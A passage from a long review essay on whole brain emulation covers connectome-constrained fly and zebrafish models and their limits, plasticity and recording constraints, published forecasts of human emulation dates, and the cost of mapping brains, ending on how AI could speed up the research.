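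In their largest test of the model against living flies, they activated 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, first in the model and then in flies whose neurons they had engineered to respond to light. In the model, 11 types made MN9 fire, and 10 of those made real flies extend the proboscis. Of the 95 types that had no effect on MN9 in the model, 4 also made real flies extend it. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis at all. Across all 164 predictions they could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% without this test.

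The model's surprising predictions are more impressive than the percentages. It predicted that taste neurons known as Ir94e suppress feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. Experiments on real flies confirmed the prediction. In a separate circuit that controls grooming of the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate the cell strongly, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both should activate it. Imaging in flies confirmed this prediction too.

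These results all concern brief reactions in two circuits. Even the strongest sugar signal made only 455 of the 127,400 model neurons fire. The model neurons have no activity of their own, so each one stays at zero until enough input arrives. The modellers therefore didn't need to silence most of the virtual brain deliberately, although Schons writes as if they had. The lack of spontaneous activity causes specific mistakes, because inhibiting a neuron that isn't firing changes nothing. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model failed on an inhibitory cell type called Phantom, which in real flies probably triggers feeding by quieting another inhibitory cell.

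Some of the results also depend on guesses about whether a neurotransmitter excites or inhibits. Glutamate can do either in flies, but the model treats it as always inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the 106-type test rose from 1% to 16%. Changing the strength of all synapses by 30% mattered less, and accuracy stayed between 85% and 88%.

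Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found the missing values by training a network. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They kept the wiring fixed and adjusted the other properties, using the methods that train AI models, until the network's activity showed how things were moving in video clips. Neurons of the same type had the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million.

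The training used no recordings of neurons, yet the results agreed well with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Taken together, the models correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to brightening or dimming light for all 32 cell types where the answer is known from experiments. They also identified the cells that real flies use to detect motion. Both the wiring and the training were necessary. A model with the real wiring but random values for everything else still predicted the responses to brightening and dimming correctly, but did poorly on the direction of motion. Training a model with only a rough map of which cell types connect gave poor predictions of activity.

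The method requires a circuit whose function researchers can define well enough to train a model to perform it, such as motion detection. Defining the training task is much harder for most of a human brain.

In a smaller result of the same kind, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one larval zebrafish and built a very simple model from the wiring. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

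### Many models fit the same map

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task, and the models ended up with different parameter values. The differences were large enough to change what some cells responded to. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the models, but in others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preferred direction. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The models with T4c reversed were less than half a percent worse at the task than those with it correct, so task error was only weak evidence of which models were right. A single recording of the real cell was much more useful. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models with the correct T4c, two of the cells that feed into it were also correct.

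Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of when this happens. They used one artificial network as a stand-in for the brain and gave a second network the same wiring but different neuron properties. Then they trained the second to match the activity of a few neurons in the first and checked whether the remaining neurons also matched. They conclude in their preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, that a connectome often doesn't determine the activity, even when the network's task is known, but that adding recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to determine it. They couldn't infer the rest of the activity from the same recordings without the connectome.

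In artificial networks and two small fly circuits, the number of neurons that researchers have to record depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains rather than on the size of the network. This is encouraging for large brains if it holds for them too, but nobody knows how many independent patterns a whole human brain's activity contains.

Matching recorded activity may still not be enough, because an emulation has to respond properly to situations that nobody recorded. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes this problem in small rhythm-producing circuits, where neurons with very different internal properties can behave identically on their own but react quite differently to the same disturbance.

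Experiments that compare real wiring with scrambled wiring can also be unfair if the model is tuned for the real wiring. In Shiu and colleagues' experiment, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the true connectome, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. However, they had set the strength of a synapse so that the real wiring would work, and they used the same setting for the shuffled networks. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu 2026) examined how much this kind of advantage matters in three other fly circuits. The fly's compass, which tracks heading with a moving bump of activity, needed its real layout however Liu tuned the models. In the vision model, a mirror image of the connectome can do the task almost as well as the original, but when Liu gave the mirror image the values tuned for the real wiring, it scored worse than a scrambled connectome in all 50 versions.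 The feeding result may well hold up in a fairer comparison, but the 1 in 100 figure probably exaggerates the effect.

Recordings of brain activity without a wiring map also have limits. For a benchmark called ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, once a second for about two hours, while the fish watched moving gratings, flashes and other patterns. The task is to predict upcoming activity from past activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a model working directly on the video beat models of individual neurons when given a short stretch of past activity, but not when given a longer one. On a type of stimulus absent from its training, it predicted the next second better than anything further ahead. Training it first on data from two other fish didn't help.

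None of these models had access to the wiring, so their scores aren't evidence against the usefulness of connectomes. Researchers are mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain. Once they finish, they could use ZAPBench to test directly whether adding the wiring improves the predictions.

### What the map leaves out

Neuromodulators allow the same wiring to produce different behaviour in different states. Flies need a cell type called Usnea to start feeding, but it made little difference in Shiu and colleagues' model. When the team blocked a gene involved in producing neuropeptides in just these cells, the flies behaved as if the cells were silent. Usnea therefore seems to work largely through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Researchers have few ways to watch such signals. In zebrafish, they have working fluorescent sensors for six signalling chemicals, including dopamine and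 noradrenaline, but the fish's brain contains more than 100 neuropeptides.

Current scans often miss gap junctions. The images used to build the fly connectome don't show them at all, so the feeding model leaves them out, and even the worm's maps are incomplete. But gap junctions are physical structures, so better imaging should be able to reveal them.

Glia are non-neuronal cells that, among other jobs, nourish neurons and clear away used neurotransmitter. Their importance for emulation is harder to judge, and Zanichelli and colleagues list it as an open question. Modellers could include the effect of glia in the properties of the neurons if that effect is slow and steady. But if glia respond to events as they happen, a model would have to represent them separately, and hardly any data exist for doing that.

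A neuron receives most of its input on branches called dendrites. Two inputs on the same branch can combine differently from two inputs that are far apart, but a point-neuron model just adds them up. The map helps by showing the branches and the position of every synapse, though it doesn't show which ion channels line the branches. How much the branches matter depends on the cell. Lappalainen and colleagues treated most of their neurons as single units, which works for small fly neurons. But they had to divide a very large one, CT1, into a separate unit for each column of the visual system, because its parts act almost independently. Mammalian neurons are generally much bigger than fly neurons, so more of them may need to be divided this way.

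*Connectomes* goes further and concludes that point-neuron models can make predictions only about populations of neurons, not single cells. That seems too pessimistic, at least for flies, because the successful grooming prediction was about a cell that occurs once on each side of the brain.

### Plasticity

The most serious omission is plasticity, the ability of synapses to change. Within a second or so, a synapse can weaken or strengthen with use, and modellers have reasonable equations for that. Lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. The slower changes depend on more molecular processes, including the production of new proteins, and scientists understand them less well.

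A model with fixed synapses could still hold a sensible conversation for a few minutes. Suppose somebody emulates a man's brain this way and a visitor introduces herself as Maria. The man's vocabulary and manners depend on synapses that formed years before the scan, which captured them. He could reply sensibly and use her name, because ongoing activity in his neurons can hold it for a short time. But that activity dies away as the conversation moves on, and no synapse has changed to store the memory, so he would not remember Maria if she came back an hour later.

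Modellers could add one of several existing learning rules to the emulation. They mostly derived these rules by stimulating neurons in set patterns in the laboratory and fitting equations to the results. Nobody knows whether the same equations hold for the irregular brain activity of everyday life. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect what people remember, but the equations have no variables for them. A slightly wrong rule would also be hard to notice, because the emulation would start out as a good copy and then learn a little differently from the original every day. It might end up resembling someone on long-term medication, or its synapses might drift into a state that no living brain could reach.

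To find the rules by which synapses change, researchers need to know a synapse's state, the signals it then received, and its state hours or days later. A scan that shows every synapse destroys the brain, so each brain gives only one snapshot. Microscopes that work in a living brain can image the same place repeatedly, but they resolve details only down to about a micrometre and reach only about a millimetre deep, which is far from enough to follow every synapse in a brain.

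Comparing brain maps from a trained animal and an untrained one wouldn't show which synapses the training changed, because the two animals never had the same synapses to begin with. Even in worms of the same age and sex, up to 40% or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Most of the differences between the two maps would therefore be ordinary variation.

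Liu's third circuit, the fly's centre for learning smells, illustrates what wiring can and can't contribute. Its Kenyon cells respond to particular odours and connect to 96 output neurons. If a Kenyon cell is active when dopamine arrives, its synapse onto the output neuron weakens, and the fly learns to associate the smell with a reward or a punishment. Liu trained models on 60 odours in sequence, then tested their memory. In the real wiring, dopamine neurons for reward and for punishment reach different output neurons. Keeping these two pathways separate improved memory no matter how Liu tuned the models, so the map does show something important about learning in this circuit.

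The connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons gave a less reassuring result. Memory accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real connections than with scrambled ones, even when Liu tuned each version separately. But it was 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from real flies. The result depended on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a particular subtype, which the map doesn't show. Imaging suggests this share is about 44%, and at that level the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Real flies do learn, so something else in the model must be wrong.

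### How much of a brain anyone can record

The objection is also right that nobody can measure these properties directly across a whole brain. The table, based mostly on Schons's figures, shows the largest share of neurons that researchers have recorded at once at single-cell resolution.

| Animal | Share of neurons | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | about 80% | About one reading a second; head held still |
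| *C. elegans* | about 50% | Constant movement; small, graded signals |
| Mouse | 1% to 2% | Microscopes reach less than a millimetre deep |
| Fruit fly | about 1% | Air-filled breathing tubes scatter light; tiny, tightly packed cells |
| Human | close to 0% | Only patients in clinical settings, and very small volumes |

Recording speed is as much of a problem as coverage. Recording a million mouse neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would give 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and about 17 trillion for a human. Sensors that respond to voltage instead of calcium are fast enough to detect single spikes. One group has used them to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a zebrafish more than 200 times a second, though only in one fish.

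Schons expects reliable whole-brain recording in small insects fairly soon if trends continue, but in mice perhaps not until late this century, if ever. Zanichelli and colleagues give a physical reason why recording is harder to scale up than mapping. Dead tissue stays still for as long as the imaging takes, so mapping a bigger brain mainly requires more time and more machines. In a living brain, light has to get in and out without harming the animal, and the activity lasts only milliseconds.

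Emulation may still be possible despite this objection. A scan that contains only wiring is not enough to make a working model. But a richer scan, or one that researchers combine with experiments on other animals, could be enough if there is an indirect way to find the missing properties.

### Finding the missing properties indirectly

One approach is to capture more information in the scan. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but can't distinguish between types of receptor, whereas expansion microscopy can. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it up to about twentyfold, which makes synapses large enough for an ordinary light microscope. They also attach glowing antibodies to the proteins they want to see. Technicians can label around five proteins in one pass and up to about 20 by staining the tissue repeatedly.

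Labels like these could show which neurons make neuropeptides, and whether a glutamate synapse excites or inhibits. Both would have helped the fly feeding model. The labels wouldn't give a synapse's strength directly, since the amount of a protein is only a clue to how strongly a living synapse responds. When Schons wrote his guide in late 2025, nobody had produced a whole connectome with molecular labels.

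Perturbation experiments can show what causes what, which passive recordings can't. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other, or because a third drives both. Switching one on and watching the other shows whether the first drives it. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to work out the input and output of every neuron in the worm this way, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. Testing every neuron won't work in a zebrafish, because it has about 100,000 neurons and stays a larva for only a few weeks.

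For larger brains, the connectome can help researchers choose which neurons to stimulate. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using it this way to build an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. Its analysis of the fly's wiring suggests that activity mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. If experiments confirm this, researchers could study the brain one circuit at a time.

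The most ambitious proposal is to learn the general relationship between structure and function in small animals, then apply it to large ones. The data, including results from perturbation experiments, would come from the same small-animal programme that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend for finding the necessary level of detail. A model trained on these data would predict a neuron's behaviour from its appearance and the proteins it contains. Researchers would then need only a labelled scan and sparse recordings for a mouse or a human.

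The fly vision model gives some reason to think this could work, because giving all cells of a type the same properties was enough to get good predictions. But the types have to be fairly fine-grained. When Lappalainen and colleagues grouped all the excitatory cells into one type and all the inhibitory cells into another, the predictions were no better than with random values. A human brain will have cell types that no fly or fish has, so some of the data would have to come from mammals. Training on other fish also failed to improve ZAPBench predictions, which is a mild warning, though it was one early attempt without any wiring data.

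Plasticity is the hardest part to infer this way, because a labelled scan still shows synapses at a single moment. Researchers could grow thousands of similar neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and destroy batches at set times to see how the molecules had changed. Each batch would stand in for the same neurons at a different time. But neurons in a dish don't sleep, and they don't receive the hormones and natural activity of a living brain. Researchers could also try to calculate the rules of plasticity by simulating the molecules in a synapse. With either method, they would still have to check any rule they found in an animal that had learned something.

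## Forecasts of when a human brain will be emulated

Published forecasts for the first human brain emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125, partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. They differ on whether the emulation must be of a specific individual or can be generic, how fast it must run, and how much it may cost.

Two forecasters who agree on all the neuroscience could name dates 30 years apart if they assume different budgets and emulation speeds. The 2008 roadmap projected that the computing power a dollar buys would grow tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. On those trends, a project with $1 billion to spend on its computer could buy what it needs 11 to 19 years before a project with $1 million. Running the emulation at a hundredth of the speed of a biological brain would bring the date forward another 7 to 13 years, though only for processing, because a slow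 emulation needs as much memory as a fast one.

### Extrapolating computing power

The roadmap's own dates are for hardware alone. For each level of detail, it estimates the earliest year in which $1 million would buy a computer fast enough to emulate a human brain in real time. The slower trend follows the price of ordinary computers, and the faster one follows the price of supercomputers. The billion-dollar columns subtract 19 years from the slower trend's dates and 11 years from the faster trend's, as the roadmap recommends.

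| Level of detail | $1 million, slower trend | $1 million, faster trend | $1 billion, slower trend | $1 billion, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: groups of neurons | 2023 | 2008 | before 2008 | before 2008 |
| 4: spiking neurons | 2042 | 2019 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 5: pieces of neurons | 2068 | 2033 | 2049 | 2022 |
| 6: small molecules | 2087 | 2044 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 7: proteins | 2093 | 2048 | 2074 | 2037 |
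| 10: single molecules | 2201 | 2111 | 2182 | 2100 |

Eighteen years on, the slower trend looks about right and the faster one far too optimistic. At an assumed $30,000 each, $1 million buys 33 H100s, which together perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ ordinary operations per second. That is enough for level 3, which the slower trend predicted for 2023. Level 4, which the faster trend predicted for 2019, needs about 450 times as much. If prices keep following the slower trend, $1 million will buy enough computing power for level 4 in about 2043.

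The roadmap was also too optimistic about memory. It predicted that by 2019, $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes that level 4 needs, but the 33 H100s that $1 million buys hold only 2.6 terabytes. Cheaper kinds of memory are slower, so they would make the data bottleneck worse.

However, a usable level 5 model may need much less computing than the roadmap assumed. The five-compartment model needs roughly 10,000 to 40,000 H100s if synapses update only when spikes arrive, which would cost $300 million to $1.2 billion at the same price. A billion-dollar project could probably buy that hardware today. Wang and Aimone also write in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that supercomputers are close to simulating the human brain at full size, and they ask whether its complexity will now be a bigger problem than its size.

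The date when computers become powerful enough to run an emulation is only the earliest possible date for one. The same method would have predicted an emulation of the worm in the 1980s. Igarashi, in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields*, tried to correct for this by extrapolating progress in connectomics, cell classification and activity recording as well as in supercomputers. He projected a cellular-level simulation of a mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset (a small monkey) brain around 2044, and a human brain probably later than 2044.

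### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined hardware with the other requirements. A Monte Carlo model runs many times with randomly drawn inputs, so that uncertainty about the inputs becomes a spread of results. Each run goes through six steps:

1. Draw the level of detail an emulation needs from a bell curve centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, roughly level 5, with a standard deviation of one level. This sets the required computing power, C.
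2. Draw a budget for the computer, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to a random resample of past computer prices. This gives M(t), the computing power a dollar buys in year t. The hardware is ready in the first year that M(t) × B reaches C.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning whole brains begins.
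5. Draw the time that scanning then takes, from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Negative draws become positive.
6. Draw the time that neuroscientists take to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This clock starts in the same year, but the standard deviation is 30 years.

The emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

T_arrival = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

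Suppose that in one run serious scanning work begins in 2030 and takes 12 years, the neuroscience takes 35 years, and a fast enough computer becomes affordable in 2058. The scan is ready in 2042, but nobody can make a working model until 2065, which is therefore that run's date.

Sandberg ran a simulation 100,000 times. Among the runs in which an emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the last technology to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

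Whether the hardware or the neuroscience is ready last affects how much warning people would get. If the hardware is last, researchers will already be emulating smaller brains and can anticipate a human emulation. But if the neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, after most people have stopped paying attention.

The median of 2064 excludes the 20% of runs in which computers never became cheap enough. With those runs included, half of all runs succeed by the early 2070s. Both dates assume that a scan can in principle be turned into a working model, because Sandberg saw no way to estimate the chance that it can't.

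An earlier version used a different record of computer prices and gave a median of 2059, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2040. The two medians are only five years apart, but this doesn't show that the model is stable, because the earlier median excludes the 51% of runs that never produced an emulation.

### The floor under computing costs

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the S-shaped curve in the earlier version. The curve flattens at about 2040, after which the price of computing never falls again. In the failed runs, growing a mind in a womb would therefore remain cheaper forever than computing one on a manufactured machine. Hanson could believe that progress would slow, but not that it would soon stop while computers were still so much more expensive than brains, which seem far from optimal. He also pointed out that a fixed budget implies an economy that never grows.

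This is a good objection to the failed runs. When Sandberg removed the floor by using a plain exponential curve that keeps rising indefinitely, the median date moved later, to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129. The exponential follows the average growth over the whole historical record, so it misses the faster growth after 2000. Computers eventually become powerful enough in every run, but they take much longer to do so.

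Changing the shape of one curve moved the median by 51 years, nearly twice the 27 years between the quartiles of the main version. The published spread accounts for uncertainty about where the S-curve lies, but not about whether an S-curve is the right shape.

### How much of the result is guesswork

Sandberg warns that the output is largely a combination of his own guesses. The date for scanning, for example, doesn't draw on measurements of any microscope. If every start year from 2014 to 2044 is equally likely, the average start is 2029. The rule for scanning adds just under 12 years on average, so the typical scan is ready in about 2041.

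In the 43% of cases where scanning or neuroscience came last, the arrival date depends only on guesses like these. In the other cases, it depends on the price record, the guessed budget, and the level of detail, which was taken from opinions at the 2007 workshop.

The model is still useful for showing how needing several technologies delays emulation. If three independent technologies each have an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three will be ready by then is one in eight. Sandberg's technologies aren't fully independent, since scanning and neuroscience share a start date, but needing all of them still pushes the result later. Someone who considers one obstacle at a time will tend to predict too early a date.

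Two of the simplifications look worse now than in 2014. Sandberg assumed enough memory would be available many years before enough processing power, but memory is now one of the tightest limits. He also left out the cost of electricity, although most of his runs needed far more power than a biological brain, and some needed more than the world was generating. Correcting either simplification would make the forecast dates later.

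### Asking people for a date

*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) looked at whether emulation could arrive by 2063. Eth and colleagues thought the biggest technical uncertainty was whether engineers could build tiny probes to record from neurons in a living brain. They were also uncertain whether the culture around the technology would be cooperative or competitive. Of four plausible scenarios, they judged the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it fairly cooperatively. That scenario could still have a probability well below half, since it only had to be more likely than each of the other three.

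The largest set of expert opinions comes from a survey that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran between August and October 2024. They emailed about 4,100 working addresses, belonging to people who had published on how the brain physically stores memories and a much larger group who had presented at a conference on computational neuroscience. They offered the memory specialists $75 and the others $20. Replies came from 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others, and 230 of the 312 respondents finished the questionnaire.

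For each animal, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would have existed. These are the median answers:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates are imprecise because respondents had to pick from a fixed list, which went up in tens from 2025 to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". The median date for a human brain, 2125, could therefore stand for anything from about 2110 to 2137.

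Because so few people replied, the respondents may also differ from neuroscientists in general. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues had a grant from CryoDAO, a Swiss research association, and two of the three work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies. However, the invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so people probably didn't reply because of an interest in uploading. A bigger problem is that experts in memory aren't necessarily good at predicting the price of microscopes.

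The answer for the worm is the most informative because researchers already have its wiring and ample computing power, yet the median respondent expected an emulation to take another two decades. These neuroscientists evidently think the hard part is learning what the neurons do, a problem that faster computers or a better map wouldn't directly solve.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, give an earlier date. In *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), the estimate from 173 forecasters was November 2073. Another Metaculus page, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016), displayed this estimate with a range from January 2042 to 2207, which includes almost every other forecast. A smaller group of 41 forecasters estimated that an hour of the first emulation's subjective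 time would cost about $7,600. At that price, a subjective year would cost $67 million. The forecasters seem to be picturing a scientific demonstration, which would come well before emulations cheap enough to employ.

Schons gives a series of milestones, each conditional on the one before. He expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years of early 2026, for about $100 million. An emulation of a mouse brain would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and one of a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. Because he allows only for delay, the late 2040s is not his central estimate but the early end of a range that extends to the late 2090s.

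Companies set the earliest targets. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, by about 2028, with a human brain as its long-term goal. But a major American programme aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by then. Unless somebody maps the rest much faster than planned, Eon's model will lack an accurate connectome and fall short of even a minimal emulation.

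The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a newer project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. A model that learns to reproduce recordings is a simulation, so even complete success wouldn't produce an emulation.

### What it costs to map a brain

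Progress in mapping brain tissue helps in judging all these dates. The largest sample of human brain imaged so far is a cubic millimetre of cortex, and a whole brain has about 1.2 million times that volume. Imaging the sample took 326 days on one electron microscope costing about $4 million. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

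*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) calculates how long different microscopes would take to image a whole brain. A microscope-year is one microscope working for one year.

| Method | Microscope-years, mouse | Microscope-years, human | Years for a human with $100 million of microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, 2020 automated system | 1,500 | 3.6 million | 9,000 |
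| Electron microscope, 61 beams | 438 | 1.05 million | 42,061 |
| Electron microscope, steered beam | 140 | 333,333 | 1,667 |
| 24-fold expansion, fast light-sheet microscope | 155 | 373,000 | 388 |
| 4.5-fold expansion, high-resolution light-sheet microscope | 4.7 | 11,363 | 34 |

A light-sheet microscope is fast because it illuminates a whole thin plane of transparent tissue at once. But expanding the tissue 24-fold in each direction increases the volume to image 13,824-fold, and would make a human brain more than 3.5 metres long. That is why the method in the fourth row needs slightly more microscope-years than the best electron microscope, although each light-sheet microscope costs much less. The method in the last row uses a sharper microscope and expands the tissue much less.

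Imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 33,000 of the steered-beam electron microscopes, at a cost of nearly $17 billion. The method in the last row would need only about 1,100 microscopes, costing $340 million in total, which a project on the scale Schons has in mind could afford.

However, nobody has used that method to trace a complete circuit. The experiment behind the figure expanded a mouse's olfactory bulb only twofold and couldn't resolve some of the dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues extrapolated its speed to a 4.5-fold expansion, assuming that the staining would be good enough and the tissue would survive. Nobody yet has a reliable way to cut brains into blocks for expansion without losing connections at the cuts, either. Collins and colleagues think a human connectome might be feasible by this route in about 25 to 50 years, but they call that estimate highly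 uncertain.

Storage is a smaller problem. The raw images of a human brain would fill about 206 exabytes, and hard disks to hold them would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices. One new compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without making neurons much harder to trace, which would bring the cost below $20 million.

### Proofreading and the cost per neuron

Until recently, the main expense was paying people to correct the software's mistakes. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on mapping a mouse brain. It estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years.

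Schons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. For mice, whose neurons are larger and more branched, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion, well above the Wellcome estimate, so one of the two figures must be wrong. To map a brain for about $1 billion, the total cost per neuron has to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion.

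The cost took nearly 40 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, or a factor of ten about every 18 years. If that pace continued, it would reach one cent in the mid-2090s, or after 2110 starting from the mouse figure of $1,000.

Two recent techniques could break that trend. Google's PATHFINDER uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how biologically plausible the result is, and the software rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. On the old trend, a reduction that large would have taken more than 30 years. It would cut the cost of proofreading a mouse neuron from $1,000 to about $12, close to the target, though proofreading a human brain at that price per neuron would still cost about $1 trillion.

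E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, instead makes the neurons easier to tell apart. Each neuron produces its own combination of marker proteins, a barcode that fluorescent antibodies reveal as a distinctive colour. Software can use the barcode to match pieces of the same neuron even across a gap in the images. Reading the barcodes can take several rounds of imaging, which multiplies the microscope time. Because the neurons have to make the proteins themselves, a human donor would presumably need gene delivery while still alive.

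If software does nearly all the proofreading, Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. He thinks one could be finished in about five years, while researchers cited by MIT's McGovern Institute estimate 10 to 15. Scaling up his mouse figure gives about $100 billion for a first human connectome at current equipment prices. That is more than the tens of billions he budgets for the entire human emulation, so his date depends on the price of mapping falling several-fold, on top of the savings from automated proofreading.

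### Why the forecasts disagree

The published dates refer to quite different achievements:

| Forecast | Date for a human | What arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 roadmap, level 5 | 2033 or 2068 | A $1 million computer that could run an emulation in real time |
| Schons | Late 2040s, plus up to 50 years | A generic human emulation |
| Igarashi | After 2044 | A cellular-level simulation |
| Collins and colleagues | About 2050 to 2075 | A connectome |
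| Eth and colleagues | By 2063 | An emulation with memories and skills intact |
| Sandberg | 2064 (middle half 2053 to 2080) | A real-time emulation, if one ever arrives |
| Metaculus | 2073 (range 2042 to 2207) | A full emulation |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) | An emulation that behaves just like the original brain |

The dates also depend on which obstacle each forecaster expects to be overcome last. In the roadmap it was computing, and in Sandberg's main version it still was more often than not. Few people who work on the problem now would agree, since a very large budget could already pay for the hardware for a fairly detailed model. Schons worries most about getting enough data, which money and engineering can speed up. The neuroscientists' answer for the worm suggests that they worry more about understanding, which is much harder to speed up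 with money.

Forecasts also disagree because they treat funding differently. Schons seems to give dates for a well-funded project, whereas the survey asked what will actually happen, which depends partly on whether anyone pays for it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That seems low, but even if the true figure were several times higher, the tens of billions of dollars needed for a human emulation would equal many years of funding for the whole field.

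The late 2040s looks too early based on the mapping evidence alone. Collins and colleagues don't expect a human connectome before about 2050, and a connectome isn't enough to build a working model. To meet the earlier date, researchers would have to map a human brain faster than these imaging specialists expect and work out how to infer what the map leaves out. Rapid progress in AI might make that possible, but the calculations above don't include it.

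Schons and the survey respondents disagree even about the smallest brains. He expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s, before the median respondent expects a worm emulation. This part of the disagreement could be settled fairly soon, because his first milestone is a validated emulation of a fly or larval fish by about 2034. His later dates all depend on that milestone, so they will have to move back too if nobody has reached it by then.

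## How advanced AI would change the date

Few forecasters of brain emulation explain how their date would change if AI did the research. The change could be large, because AI could do the calculation and design far faster than people. The rest of the work is waiting for cells to grow, chemicals to soak in and animals to act during experiments, and AI would have to wait nearly as long as human researchers do.

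### What AI could speed up

Advanced AI would most clearly help with neuron tracing, and AI has already delivered much of that gain. Google's PATHFINDER cut human checking about 80-fold, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts that very advanced AI would make the remaining cost almost disappear. AI agents can also write large programs and prove long-open theorems with little human help, and those skills should apply to any part of emulation that can be done entirely on a computer.

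One such part is a test Sandberg devised, called the "neural pretty printer". A program takes an artificial network that researchers already understand, converts it into realistic neurons, folds them into a virtual piece of brain and produces fake scans of it. The researchers then check whether their software can recover the original network from the scans. AI could run such tests continuously, but the fake tissue contains only the biology that its designers thought to include.

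*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue between Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a researcher known as davidad, ranks the tasks in brain emulation by how soon AI could take them over. Image processing comes first, followed by building models that predict neural activity from a scan, getting more data from less light in microscopes, and engineering the microscopes themselves. Running the factories and repairing the machines come last. The participants also expect AI to have trouble working out what a failing model lacks, because researchers can often hide a model's flaws by adjusting its parameters until it fits the data.

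Some steps take physical time whoever is in charge:

- Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them.
- A cubic millimetre of brain takes four to five days to embed in gel, expand, stain and image. A human brain has 1.2 million of these blocks. Technicians can process them in parallel, but the chemistry for a whole brain still takes at least several weeks.
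- Manufacturers worldwide build only a few hundred research microscopes of the right kinds each year.
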